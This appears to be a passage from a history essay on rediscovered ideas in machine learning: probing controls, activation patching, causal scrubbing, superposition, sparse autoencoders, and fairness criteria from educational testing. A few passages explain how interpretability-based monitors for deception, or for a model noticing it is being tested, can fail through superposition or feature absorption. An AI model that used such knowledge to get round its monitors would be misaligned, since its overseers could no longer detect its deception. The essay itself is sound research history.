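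Noël writes that the control-task standard "has not reached the construction examined here". The standard cannot be applied directly because these probes are built from one set of prompts and tested on another, without training on the test's labels. Noël therefore adapted it and found that a direction designed to carry no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of each published score.

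*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the 2019 method much as Hewitt and Liang intended. It describes probes that predict whether an internal state, copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning, will help the model answer directly. States from some positions in the reasoning help more than states from others, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

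### Swapping activity between inputs

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, and the network may never use it. *Activation patching* tests whether the network uses the information by replacing part of its internal activity with activity from another input.

A toy network adds three numbers by computing an inner sum of the first two, then adding the third. On the input (1, 2, 3), the inner sum is 3 and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), the inner sum is 9. If the network runs on (1, 2, 3) again with its inner sum replaced by the 9 from the second input, the output is 9 + 3 = 12, which shows that the network uses the inner sum to compute its answer. If the network also stored a copy of the first number but never used it, a probe could read that copy perfectly, but swapping it would leave the output at 6.

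One swap can still mislead a researcher, because the inner values in a real network are unlabelled and their meaning has to be inferred from how the output changes. A network that began by adding the *second* and third numbers would also give 12, because its inner sum on (4, 5, 6) is 11 and 1 + 11 = 12. Using (4, 5, 7) as the second input separates the two explanations, because the original network still gives 12 while the alternative gives 13.

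Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues, both in 2020, with the first uses of activation patching on neural networks. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used it in their paper on ROME, a method for editing a language model. The same year, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, credited the technique to the ROME paper in a popular guide. Nanda also classed patching as mechanistic interpretability and ROME as something else. Saphra and Wiegreffe take this as a sign that the label had more to do with people than with methods. The mistaken credit does not show that Meng's group overlooked the 2020 papers. But anyone who learned the field from the guide would have dated the technique two years too late, and might not have looked for what Vig's and Geiger's groups had already found with it.

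### A missing citation

Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, introduced a related test called *causal scrubbing* in late 2022. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites posts about it on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers.

The method tests a proposed explanation of how a network works. It replaces internal activity with activity from other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right, and checks whether the network still behaves as before. In the toy network, the explanation might be that the inner value depends only on the sum of the first two numbers. If so, replacing the inner value from (1, 2, 3) with the one from (3, 0, 8) should leave the output at 6.

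Geiger and colleagues had been developing a similar test since 2020. To check whether a simple program, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third", faithfully summarizes a network, they make the same swap in both and compare the results. When a forum reader suggested that causal scrubbing might be another case of duplicated effort, one of its authors replied that the team had known Geiger's work before writing the post, considered it importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it. The author hoped to correct this in a forthcoming paper.

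The author gave this account from memory after a complaint, but there is no particular reason to doubt it. If it is right, causal scrubbing was not a rediscovery, although the missing citation made it look like one. The claim that the methods differ is also reasonable, since causal scrubbing checks that a swap leaves the behaviour unchanged, while the earlier method checks that a swap changes the output as predicted. They are still similar enough that readers needed the reference.

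### What the newer community added

The newer community's best-known finding about language models concerns *induction heads*. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier in the text. The newer community showed that they can work together to continue a pattern. Given A B A B A, for example, they help the model predict B by finding an earlier A and copying what followed it. NLP researchers had already described individual heads that behaved predictably. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the work on induction heads went further by explaining how pairs of heads interact, and that it excited the older community too. They also acknowledge that the newer community more often used causal tests to support its claims about attention heads.

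New people arrived through training programmes such as MATS, which has brought in researchers from outside machine learning since 2021. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, gave millions of dollars in grants. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer community with making interpretability popular, which is more convincing because they belong to the older group and had reason to resent the newcomers. If the newer group had spent its first year reading the NLP literature, it would have avoided some repetition but might also have adopted that field's questions about grammar and been slower to study complete mechanisms.

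### How far the two had merged by 2026

By 2024 many NLP researchers were calling their own work mechanistic interpretability, partly because students and funders were looking for it. Saphra and Wiegreffe thought sharing a name had not yet united these researchers with the existing mechanistic interpretability community. The two groups still differed in their interests and in where they preferred to publish.

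Two years later, Saphra and people from both communities co-wrote *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey. It describes how scattered groups "increasingly converged under this term", traces the field's history to work on neural networks in the 1980s and earlier, and recommends control tasks to anyone who trains probes. Barez, Wu and colleagues have an interest in presenting interpretability as a single field, but their collaboration is evidence that the groups had moved closer. Experimental practice was less uniform, as Noël had found three months before the survey appeared. Research on whether models know they are being tested still lacked the kind of control that Hewitt and Liang had introduced seven years earlier.

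## Superposition and sparse dictionaries

A probe can find only a property that somebody thought to look for. To learn about dangers that nobody has thought of, safety researchers want a full list of a network's *features*, the properties of the input that the network represents, such as a dog's face or text in German. They can't get this list by going through the neurons one by one, because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

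Between 2020 and 2023, researchers in mechanistic interpretability worked out this explanation and a way to separate the overlapping features. Computer scientists at Princeton had already described word meanings as being in "superposition" in 2016, and another group had used a closely related method on a language model in March 2021.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons, so every representation is a point in a plane, and the network has three features to store. It can give each feature an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. It stores an input by adding the arrows of the features present. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the total with that feature's arrow, which means multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and that of two different arrows is cos 120°,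 or −0.5. The network then sets negative readings to zero, a standard step called a ReLU.

| Features present | Raw readings | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With the triangle arrangement, the network recovers a single feature perfectly and two together at half strength, while three cancel out. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, then exactly one is present in 13.5% of inputs and two or more in only 0.7%. A network that kept two features at right angles and dropped the third would make errors on the 5% of inputs that contain the third. If each feature were present half the time, however, two or more would occur together in half of all inputs, and the triangle would be a poor arrangement.

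Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. One experiment used five features of differing importance and two dimensions. When every feature was present in every input, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions, because nothing removed the negative readings.

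Elhage and colleagues warn that superposition can also make simple monitors misleading. Such a monitor might check whether a representation points in roughly the same direction as known examples of deception, but unrelated features may point in similar directions too.

### Sparse coding, from images to language models

If only a few features are active at once, it is often possible to work out which ones from the total. *Sparse coding*, or dictionary learning, estimates both the arrows and the amounts from data. Let *x* be a representation, Φ a table whose columns are the arrows (the "dictionary"), and α the list of amounts. The method looks for the Φ and α that minimise, over all the data,

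‖*x* − Φα‖² + λ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |α<sub>*i*</sub>|.

The first term is the error in reconstructing *x*. The second penalises the total size of the amounts, with weight λ. Some versions instead allow at most *k* of the amounts to be nonzero. Some such restriction is essential, because a dictionary with more arrows than dimensions can usually rebuild the same representation in infinitely many ways.

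The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed sparse coding in papers of 1996 and 1997 to explain how the brain might represent natural images. Elhage and colleagues cite the 1997 paper. They also cite a 1989 paper by Simon Thorpe on local and distributed coding, and borrow its example of four shapes in four colours. A "local" code gives each of the 16 combinations its own neuron. A code with four shape neurons and four colour neurons needs only eight. A binary code needs only four, since four on-off neurons have 16 possible patterns, but it fails when two items appear together. If 0011 means a red triangle and 0101 a blue square, then switching on the neurons for both gives 0111, which means something else. Elhage and colleagues point out that people have called both of the shorter codes "distributed", though only the binary one resembles superposition.

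Elhage and colleagues cite some research on word vectors as well, but they left out the papers that applied sparse coding to them. A word vector is a list of numbers that summarises which other words tend to appear near a given word. In 2015 Faruqui and colleagues used sparse coding to turn word vectors into representations that helped with many language tasks. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, then asked what happens to a word with several meanings, such as "tie". Under a simple statistical model of how people produce text, they proved that its vector is approximately a weighted average of the vectors that its meanings would have had as separate words. The weights are the meanings' frequencies. If 300 of 400 uses of "tie" refer to clothing and 100 to a drawn match, then

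*v*<sub>tie</sub> ≈ 0.75 *v*<sub>clothing</sub> + 0.25 *v*<sub>match</sub>.

Arora and colleagues called such words "polysemous" and wrote that their senses lie in "linear superposition". A single word's vector is not enough to recover its senses, so they applied sparse coding to the vectors of all words at once. This produced about 2,000 shared "atoms of discourse". An atom for clothing would help build the vectors for "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie".

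A word vector is the same in every sentence, but a language model's representation of a word depends on the context. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) extended the method to BERT, a 12-layer language model. They were dissatisfied with probes, partly because a probe can only confirm structure the researcher already has in mind. Using their dictionary, they found some patterns they had not expected, such as a measurement followed by its conversion, as in "56 inches (140 cm)".

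Another of its elements responded to "left" as a verb, as in "he left the room". In BERT's lowest layer, this element was no more active for the verb than for other uses of the word, but by layer 4 it separated them almost completely. A classifier that used only this element's activity scored 96.5 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. This is a single word and the margin is tiny, but the dictionary learned the distinction without any labels.

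Yun and colleagues cite both Faruqui's and Arora's groups. In this line of research, then, each step built openly on the one before.

### What the newer papers added

Chris Olah's group came to the idea of superposition by studying image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They also followed a car-detecting neuron's connections to the next layer, where the network spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons and works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. This was a conjecture based on a few examples, but they had traced the mixing through the weights of a trained network, which nobody in the word-vector research had done.

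*Toy Models* tested the conjecture experimentally. Its main result is new rather than a rediscovery of Arora's. The vector for "tie" always contains every sense of the word, and Arora's 2016 theory explains why those senses add up. Elhage and colleagues studied features that are present in some inputs and absent from others, and explained when a network gains by storing more of them than it has dimensions.

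However, the history it gives is incomplete. It names two separate origins for the idea of superposition in neural networks, the conjecture by Olah's group and a 2019 paper about storing several whole models in one set of weights, but does not cite Faruqui, Arora or Yun. It also recommends sparse coding for finding the features inside language models, and warns that this would be a major engineering challenge, without mentioning that Yun's group had tried it on BERT eighteen months earlier.

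It is unclear whether anyone in Elhage's group knew of this work. Olshausen co-wrote the BERT paper, and Olah and colleagues had thanked him for comments in 2020, but that was a year before the paper appeared. Renaming does not explain the neglect, since Arora's and Yun's groups both used the word "superposition" and Yun's put it in their title.

A year later, many of the same people corrected the omission in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which credits Faruqui, Arora and Yun, as well as Subramanian and colleagues, who had already used a sparse autoencoder on word vectors. It also credits Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who tried the method on a small transformer in 2022 in response to *Toy Models*. Their work led to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Hoagy Cunningham and others, 2023), published a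 few weeks before *Towards Monosemanticity*. The two 2023 papers are a parallel discovery, though both groups started from the same suggestion.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Ordinary sparse coding has to search for the best amounts separately for every representation. A sparse autoencoder learns a formula that estimates them in one step:

*f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>e</sub>(*x* − *b*<sub>d</sub>) + *b*<sub>e</sub>)

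*x̂* = *W*<sub>d</sub> *f* + *b*<sub>d</sub>.

The encoder, *W*<sub>e</sub>, takes the dot product of the representation with one list of weights for each dictionary element, and the ReLU sets negative results to zero. The decoder, *W*<sub>d</sub>, contains the arrows, each of length 1, and adds them in the amounts *f* to give the reconstruction *x̂*. The *b* terms are adjustable offsets. Training minimises the same kind of objective as before, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub>. In the three-feature example, the encoder could recover any single feature exactly by using the three arrows as its weights and setting the offsets to zero.

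Bricken and colleagues tried several classic sparse-coding methods before settling on the autoencoder. It can learn from billions of examples, which they thought necessary for a model trained on varied text. They also worried that the classic methods might be powerful enough to find features that the language model itself cannot access, because its layers use much the same simple arithmetic as the autoencoder.

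Bricken and colleagues tested the autoencoder on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 elements on 8 billion representations, and studied one with 4,096 elements in detail. Many elements, such as those for French text and for words in capitals, were much easier to interpret than the neurons. The main advances over the work on BERT were the scale and this detailed checking. Bricken and colleagues also say that Yun's dictionary had fewer elements than the space had dimensions, so it could not have separated features in superposition. But Yun and colleagues write that their dictionaries typically have more elements than dimensions, so this difference is in doubt.

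### Casper's charge of renaming

In early 2023, before the sparse autoencoder papers, the safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that the safety community had given new names to an old problem. Since about 2012, deep-learning researchers had used the word "entanglement" for representations that mix the separate factors behind the data, such as an object's shape and its lighting. By 2022 there were enough papers on "disentangling" these factors for a survey. Casper complained that Olah and his coauthors hardly engaged with this research in their 2017 and 2020 papers, although they seemed to know of it. He also listed Arora's paper, Thorpe's "distributed coding" and a 2019 method called "semantic bottlenecking" as work on similar ideas.

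Casper thought the new terms had done harm because newcomers who learned them would not find the older papers. He cited a 2022 paper in which Anthropic researchers tried to make neurons easier to interpret by having neurons in the same layer compete. Researchers had long used such competition to reduce entanglement, and even AlexNet, the famous 2012 image classifier, had used a form of it. Casper said the paper discussed little of this earlier work and so made its technique look newer than it was.

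One reader of Casper's post objected that groups often work on the same idea under different names, and that this can be healthy because each group brings a slightly different view and separate names help keep the views distinct. The same reader said that anyone can, with hindsight, find a paper's basic idea in something older, and that Casper had not produced an older paper that made the same points with similar experiments. Another reader defended reinvention itself, arguing that people do not see everything that follows from what they know, so a new description can be a shortcut to conclusions they would otherwise have missed. This reader added that working something out afresh teaches skills that reading the answer does not.

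Casper replied that reframing can help or harm, and that nobody had shown a benefit in this case. He said the differences in terminology had confused him, and that research on disentanglement had produced useful methods while the safety community's work on the problem had not.

The papers support Casper on "polysemantic" neurons more than on superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, so each is polysemantic and the representation is entangled. But there is no superposition, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. Three features in two dimensions would be in superposition, and no rotation could give each its own axis. Bricken and colleagues draw the same distinction, writing that disentanglement research typically looks for as many factors as there are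 dimensions, whereas superposition involves more.

Olah and colleagues said in 2020 that disentangling representations was "essentially the problem" they faced with polysemantic neurons, but they gave it one sentence. *Toy Models* has a section on it, which Casper acknowledged was much more thorough. Polysemanticity may also be a new name for a concept from neuroscience. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) states that neuroscientists usually call it "mixed selectivity". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes the two, because mixed selectivity concerns responses to combinations of task variables rather than to unrelated things.

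It is fair to ask for an older paper with the same experiment, and neither the word-vector papers nor the work on BERT contains the experiment in *Toy Models*. They do contain at least part of the later plan to use sparse coding on language models, so the missing citations to Arora and Yun are a better example for Casper than entanglement. There is also some evidence for the defence of reframing. Elhage's group thought of polysemantic neurons as a way to save space, which led them to ask when a network would save space this way, and their answer prompted two teams to build sparse autoencoders. However, Yun's group had already reached a similar method without that idea.

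Later experiments also cast doubt on how much disentanglement methods would have helped. Bricken and colleagues tried to train language models without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain this, they imagine four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different word, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron detects only A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and must otherwise guess among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it detects A or B, the model must always guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that detects two features. Competition between neurons seemed to make some neurons clearer and others less clear. Mahinpei and colleagues had seen the same side effect in a different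 setting, so wider reading might at least have given some warning.

### Old weaknesses in the new method

The penalty in sparse coding makes the measured strength of a feature too low. If a feature is present with strength 1, the autoencoder's estimate is the value of *f* that minimises (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the estimate is 0.9.

The penalty can also favour the wrong elements. Suppose a network represents "red" and "triangle" by arrows at right angles. Describing a red triangle with both incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single "red triangle" element pointing halfway between them incurs only √2 λ, or about 1.4λ, so the penalty favours including it in a large dictionary. The result is Thorpe's local code, which the method can impose even if the network doesn't use it. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of elements for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics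 and another for "the" in mathematics. They accept that the penalty may be partly responsible, but suspect that the model does make some of these distinctions. They also say that there may be no correct number of features to find.

A related problem, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024 as "feature absorption", is worse for monitoring. Every dachshund is a dog, so an autoencoder can lower its penalty by including "dog" in its "dachshund" element and leaving the general "dog" element off for dachshunds. Someone who watches the "dog" element will then miss the dachshunds, and a "deception" element could similarly miss particular kinds of deception. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites their work and proposes a change to the training method.

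Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that sparse autoencoders are open to many of the old criticisms of probes, especially that they do not show whether the model uses what they find. This is a fair criticism of the method, which is trained only to reconstruct representations, but less fair of Bricken's paper, which validated some elements by checking their effects on the model's output.

Researchers were slower to apply another lesson from probing, the need for a good baseline. Bricken's and Cunningham's groups argued that dictionary elements were easier to interpret than neurons, which left open whether they were better than simpler tools at any practical task. In 2025 Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 labelled datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They chose conditions in which they expected a dictionary to help, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike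 the training data. Probes that used dictionary elements sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing the best for each task did not consistently improve results.

AxBench, another 2025 comparison, tested both steering and detection in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The best way to steer the models towards a concept was to write an instruction in the prompt. One of the best ways to detect a concept was simply to subtract the average representation of texts without it from the average representation of texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

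These tests are strong evidence against using a sparse autoencoder to find something that people can already label. They provide less evidence about its original purpose of finding features that nobody had thought to label, which a probe cannot do. Researchers still use and study the method. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (October 2026), a critical survey, cites work that uses it to steer a model's reasoning, strengthen refusals and remove knowledge, along with a theoretical study of its limits.

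Researchers are still far from a complete list of features. In September 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reported that nobody had measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from superposition. It also described evidence that some models represent certain concepts in ways that a single direction can't capture. A dictionary of single directions could at best split such a concept across several entries.

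## Fairness criteria from educational testing

A developer can often check whether a model treats groups of people fairly using only each person's group, the model's prediction for them and what actually happened. In 2016, machine learning researchers proposed several definitions of fairness based on these three facts and proved that some of them conflict. Educational testers had published most of the same definitions between 1966 and 1976, along with an early proof of the conflict.

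### Fair tests after the Civil Rights Act

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by larger employers and by institutions that receive federal money, including universities. Employers and universities used tests to choose people, so testing researchers began looking for ways to measure bias in the tests. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the definitions these researchers came up with.

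Anne Cleary gave the first formal definition of test bias in 1966. A college can draw a straight line that predicts applicants' later grades from their test scores. Cleary called the test biased if the line's predictions were consistently too high or too low for members of some group. For example, if the line predicts a grade average of 2.8 for everyone who scores 500, but members of one group with that score average 3.1, the test underrates that group. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they earned.

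Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness depends on how a college uses test scores. Even if one regression line fits both groups, a single pass mark can admit too few people from the group with lower scores. He wanted each group's share of places to match its share of successes. If 50 of 100 people in one group would succeed and 20 of 100 in another, a college that admits 25 from the first group should admit 10 from the second.

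The same year, Richard Darlington restated Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria in terms of correlations and showed that they impose different requirements. Let *c* be the correlation between group and outcome, and *v* the correlation between test score and outcome. Each criterion specifies how strongly the score may correlate with group. The last column uses 0.2 for *c*, the value in Darlington's graph, and 0.5 for *v*.

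| Criterion | Permitted correlation of score with group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | *c*/*v* | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | *c* | 0.2 |
| No link between group and score among people with the same outcome | *c* × *v* | 0.1 |
| No link between group and score at all | 0 | 0 |

Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria agree only if the test predicts perfectly (*v* = 1) or if group and outcome are uncorrelated (*c* = 0). The same conditions apply to Cleary's criterion and the one in the third row. Oddly, Cleary's criterion also lets a test's scores follow group membership more closely the worse the test predicts. If *c* were 0.2 and *v* were 0.1, the score would need a correlation of 2 with group, which is impossible.

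In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Robert Linn described but did not recommend a criterion under which the people selected from each group are equally likely to succeed. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick extended Cole's criterion to people who would fail and Linn's to people who are turned down.

### The COMPAS dispute

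COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against black defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) gives the tool's error rates for Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low-risk.

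Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, since about the same share of people who received it in each group went on to reoffend. Other critics of ProPublica showed that this was also true of each individual score. The two sides used the same data but different definitions of fairness.

Researchers soon put those definitions into mathematical form. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers scores meant as probabilities. Its first condition is *calibration*, which requires, for example, that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend in each group. The other two conditions are that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. Chouldechova worked with a simpler division into high and low risk. She defined *predictive parity* as people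 rated high-risk being equally likely to reoffend in each group, and *error rate balance* as both groups having the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) addressed discrimination more generally and used credit scores as its example. Its *equalized odds* is the same requirement as error rate balance. The paper also proposed a weaker version, *equal opportunity*, which applies only to people with the good outcome. For instance, borrowers who would repay a loan should be equally likely to get one whatever their race.

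### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose there are 100 people in group A, of whom 50 reoffend, and 100 in group B, of whom 20 reoffend. A tool flags some people in each group as high-risk, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders whom the tool flags | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Non-reoffenders whom the tool flags | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

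The tool flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and a flagged person is equally likely to reoffend in either group. But non-reoffenders in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. In group A, the tool flags 50 people, of whom 40 reoffend, so it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 non-reoffenders (20%). In group B, it wrongly flags 4 of the 80 non-reoffenders (5%).

Chouldechova gives the general relation. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *PPV* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *FNR* the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, then the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags is

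FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

With PPV at 0.8 and FNR at 0.2, the FPR is 0.20 when the reoffending rate *p* is 0.5 and 0.05 when *p* is 0.2. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool with the same PPV in both cannot have the same FPR and FNR in both.

The designer could equalise the error rates by having the tool flag 16 of the 80 non-reoffenders in group B. Then only half of the 32 people flagged in group B would reoffend, compared with 80% in group A, and a judge who knew this would have reason to take the flag less seriously for group B. Alternatively, the tool could miss more reoffenders. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. In the 2017 revision of *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova calculates that the tool would have to miss about 70% of black reoffenders to bring the false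 alarm rate for black defendants down to the rate for white defendants while keeping the meaning of a high-risk rating the same.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. Calibration implies that all the scores in a group add up to its number of reoffenders. Let *x* be the average score of non-reoffenders and *y* the average score of reoffenders, both of which must be the same in the two groups. For groups A and B,

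50*x* + 50*y* = 50

80*x* + 20*y* = 20.

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means the tool predicts everyone perfectly. If the groups had equal rates of reoffending, the two equations would be the same and other solutions would exist. Perfect prediction and equal rates are therefore the only exceptions, and they correspond to Darlington's two from 1971.

### Which criteria match

Hutchinson and Mitchell compared the old and new criteria one by one. In the table, *G* is a person's group and *R* is their test score. *Y* is 1 if they succeed and 0 if they fail, but Cleary's *Y* can also be a grade. *D* is 1 if the college or employer selects them and 0 otherwise. *P*(*Y* = 1 ∣ *D* = 1, *G*) is the probability that someone in group *G* succeeds, given that they were selected, and E means an average.

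| Testing criterion | Must be equal across groups | Machine learning counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary, 1966 | E(*Y* ∣ *R*, *G*), as a straight line | Calibration, in Chouldechova's sense | Near |
| Thorndike, 1971 | *P*(*D* = 1 ∣ *G*) / *P*(*Y* = 1 ∣ *G*) | None | None |
| Cole, 1973 | *P*(*D* = 1 ∣ *Y* = 1, *G*) | Equal opportunity | Exact |
| Linn, 1973 | *P*(*Y* = 1 ∣ *D* = 1, *G*) | Predictive parity | Exact |
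| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | Cole's, and *P*(*D* = 0 ∣ *Y* = 0, *G*) | Equalized odds | Exact |
| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | Linn's, and *P*(*Y* = 0 ∣ *D* = 0, *G*) | Sufficiency, for yes-or-no decisions | Exact |

Cleary's criterion is only a near match because two groups can share a prediction line even if their outcomes at a particular score differ. The third and fourth rows of Darlington's table are near matches for equalized odds and for *demographic parity*, which requires that decisions be unrelated to group. Both matches become exact if the variables are normally distributed, but a yes-or-no outcome such as reoffending is not. Robert Guion's 1966 rule that people with equal chances of succeeding at a job should have equal chances of being hired is a special case of a 2012 proposal to treat similar people similarly.

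Hutchinson and Mitchell found no common name in machine learning for Thorndike's ratio, although some training methods use related constraints. The tool in the example satisfies Thorndike's criterion because it flags as many people as reoffend in each group. Any tool that satisfies both Cole's criterion and Linn's also satisfies Thorndike's, because Thorndike's ratio is Cole's probability divided by Linn's.

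Criteria with the same formula can apply to decisions with different stakes. Testers were studying selection for a benefit, whereas COMPAS flags people for possible punishment. If "success" means staying out of trouble and "selection" means a low-risk rating, the tool in the example fails Cole's criterion, because it gives a low-risk rating to 80% of those who stay out of trouble in group A and 95% in group B. Someone who took a criterion from the testing literature would still have had to decide which people it should protect.

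### What the later authors knew

Neither Hardt and colleagues nor Kleinberg and colleagues cite any of the testing papers. Hardt's group refers readers to surveys of legal and social research on discrimination, and none of the 30 works Kleinberg's group cites comes from the testing literature. Neither group uses the testing researchers' names for the criteria, so equal opportunity and equalized odds look like rediscoveries, though this can't be proved.

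Chouldechova knew that testers had worked on the subject. The October 2016 version of the paper traces one criterion to educational and psychological testing and calls it "test fairness". Chouldechova cites studies that had applied testers' standards to tools for predicting crime, but not Cleary, Thorndike, or Petersen and Novick. The revision four months later calls the same criterion "calibration" and mentions testing in one short passage. This small change of name made the connection to testing harder to find for readers who saw only the later version.

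Kleinberg's group, Chouldechova, and a group led by Sam Corbett-Davies reached the 2016 impossibility results in parallel, within weeks of one another, and the first two acknowledged the others' work as concurrent. By November 2018 some researchers in the field had found the older literature. That month Hutchinson and Mitchell, who both worked at Google, posted their history, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of definitions, cited Cleary. Hutchinson and Mitchell thank Hardt for "invaluable conversations", so at least one of the later authors was willing to help with the comparison.

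### Why the testing debate faded

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to fair selection, opening with Petersen and Novick's paper. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, work on mathematical definitions of fair testing seems to have stopped almost immediately afterward. In 2001, Cole wrote that the research had produced no agreed way to tell whether a test was fair.

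One problem was that the criteria conflicted and there was no mathematical basis for choosing among them. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt argued in 1976 that each criterion depended on an ethical position, such as judging people strictly as individuals or giving groups proportional representation. Linn wrote the same year that researchers should state these values openly. Petersen and Novick wanted to drop parity between groups and have institutions compare the benefits and harms of their decisions, giving some weight to reducing disadvantage.

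Petersen and Novick also rejected what is now called equalized odds, partly because they mistakenly thought it required both groups to have the same rate of success. The adjusted tool in the example is a counterexample, because it flags 80% of reoffenders and 20% of non-reoffenders in both groups, although the groups reoffend at rates of 50% and 20%. A computer scientist who read the 1976 paper forty years later would have found the criterion alongside faulty advice against using it.

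Testers meanwhile turned to a more manageable problem, bias in single questions. A question shows *differential item functioning* if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. A reading test might include a passage about skiing, which is easier for people who have skied. Testers usually estimate ability from the score on the whole test, so they don't have to wait years for grades or job records. They can also change or remove a biased question, but have little control over how a college uses the scores. The method became standard and is still used.

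The law limited what testers could do about the other problem. In 1981 the US Employment Service began ranking each applicant only against others of the same ethnic group, a practice known as "race-norming". It began without public debate but was highly controversial by the mid-1980s, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned it.

Hutchinson and Mitchell conclude that the research died out as it moved away from the practical needs of society, politics and the law. This is plausible, but they infer the field's motives from its publications and later recollections. Testers could also have turned to studying individual test questions because they found that work more useful.

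### What machine learning could have learned

The most immediate lesson was that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute could not both get what they wanted. A reader who knew Darlington's paper might have pointed this out in May 2016. Machine learning researchers worked it out for themselves by September, so neglecting the older proof delayed them by about four months.

Other lessons from testing were less mathematical. Thorndike had warned in 1971 that all these criteria assume the measured outcome is accurate and unbiased. The same problem affects COMPAS, because the data record who was caught rather than who committed a crime. In her 2017 revision, Chouldechova notes that American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, tests of a tool's fairness can mislead. Hardt and colleagues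 achieve equal opportunity by setting a different threshold for each race, which an American employer probably could not do with a hiring test because of the 1991 ban on race-norming.

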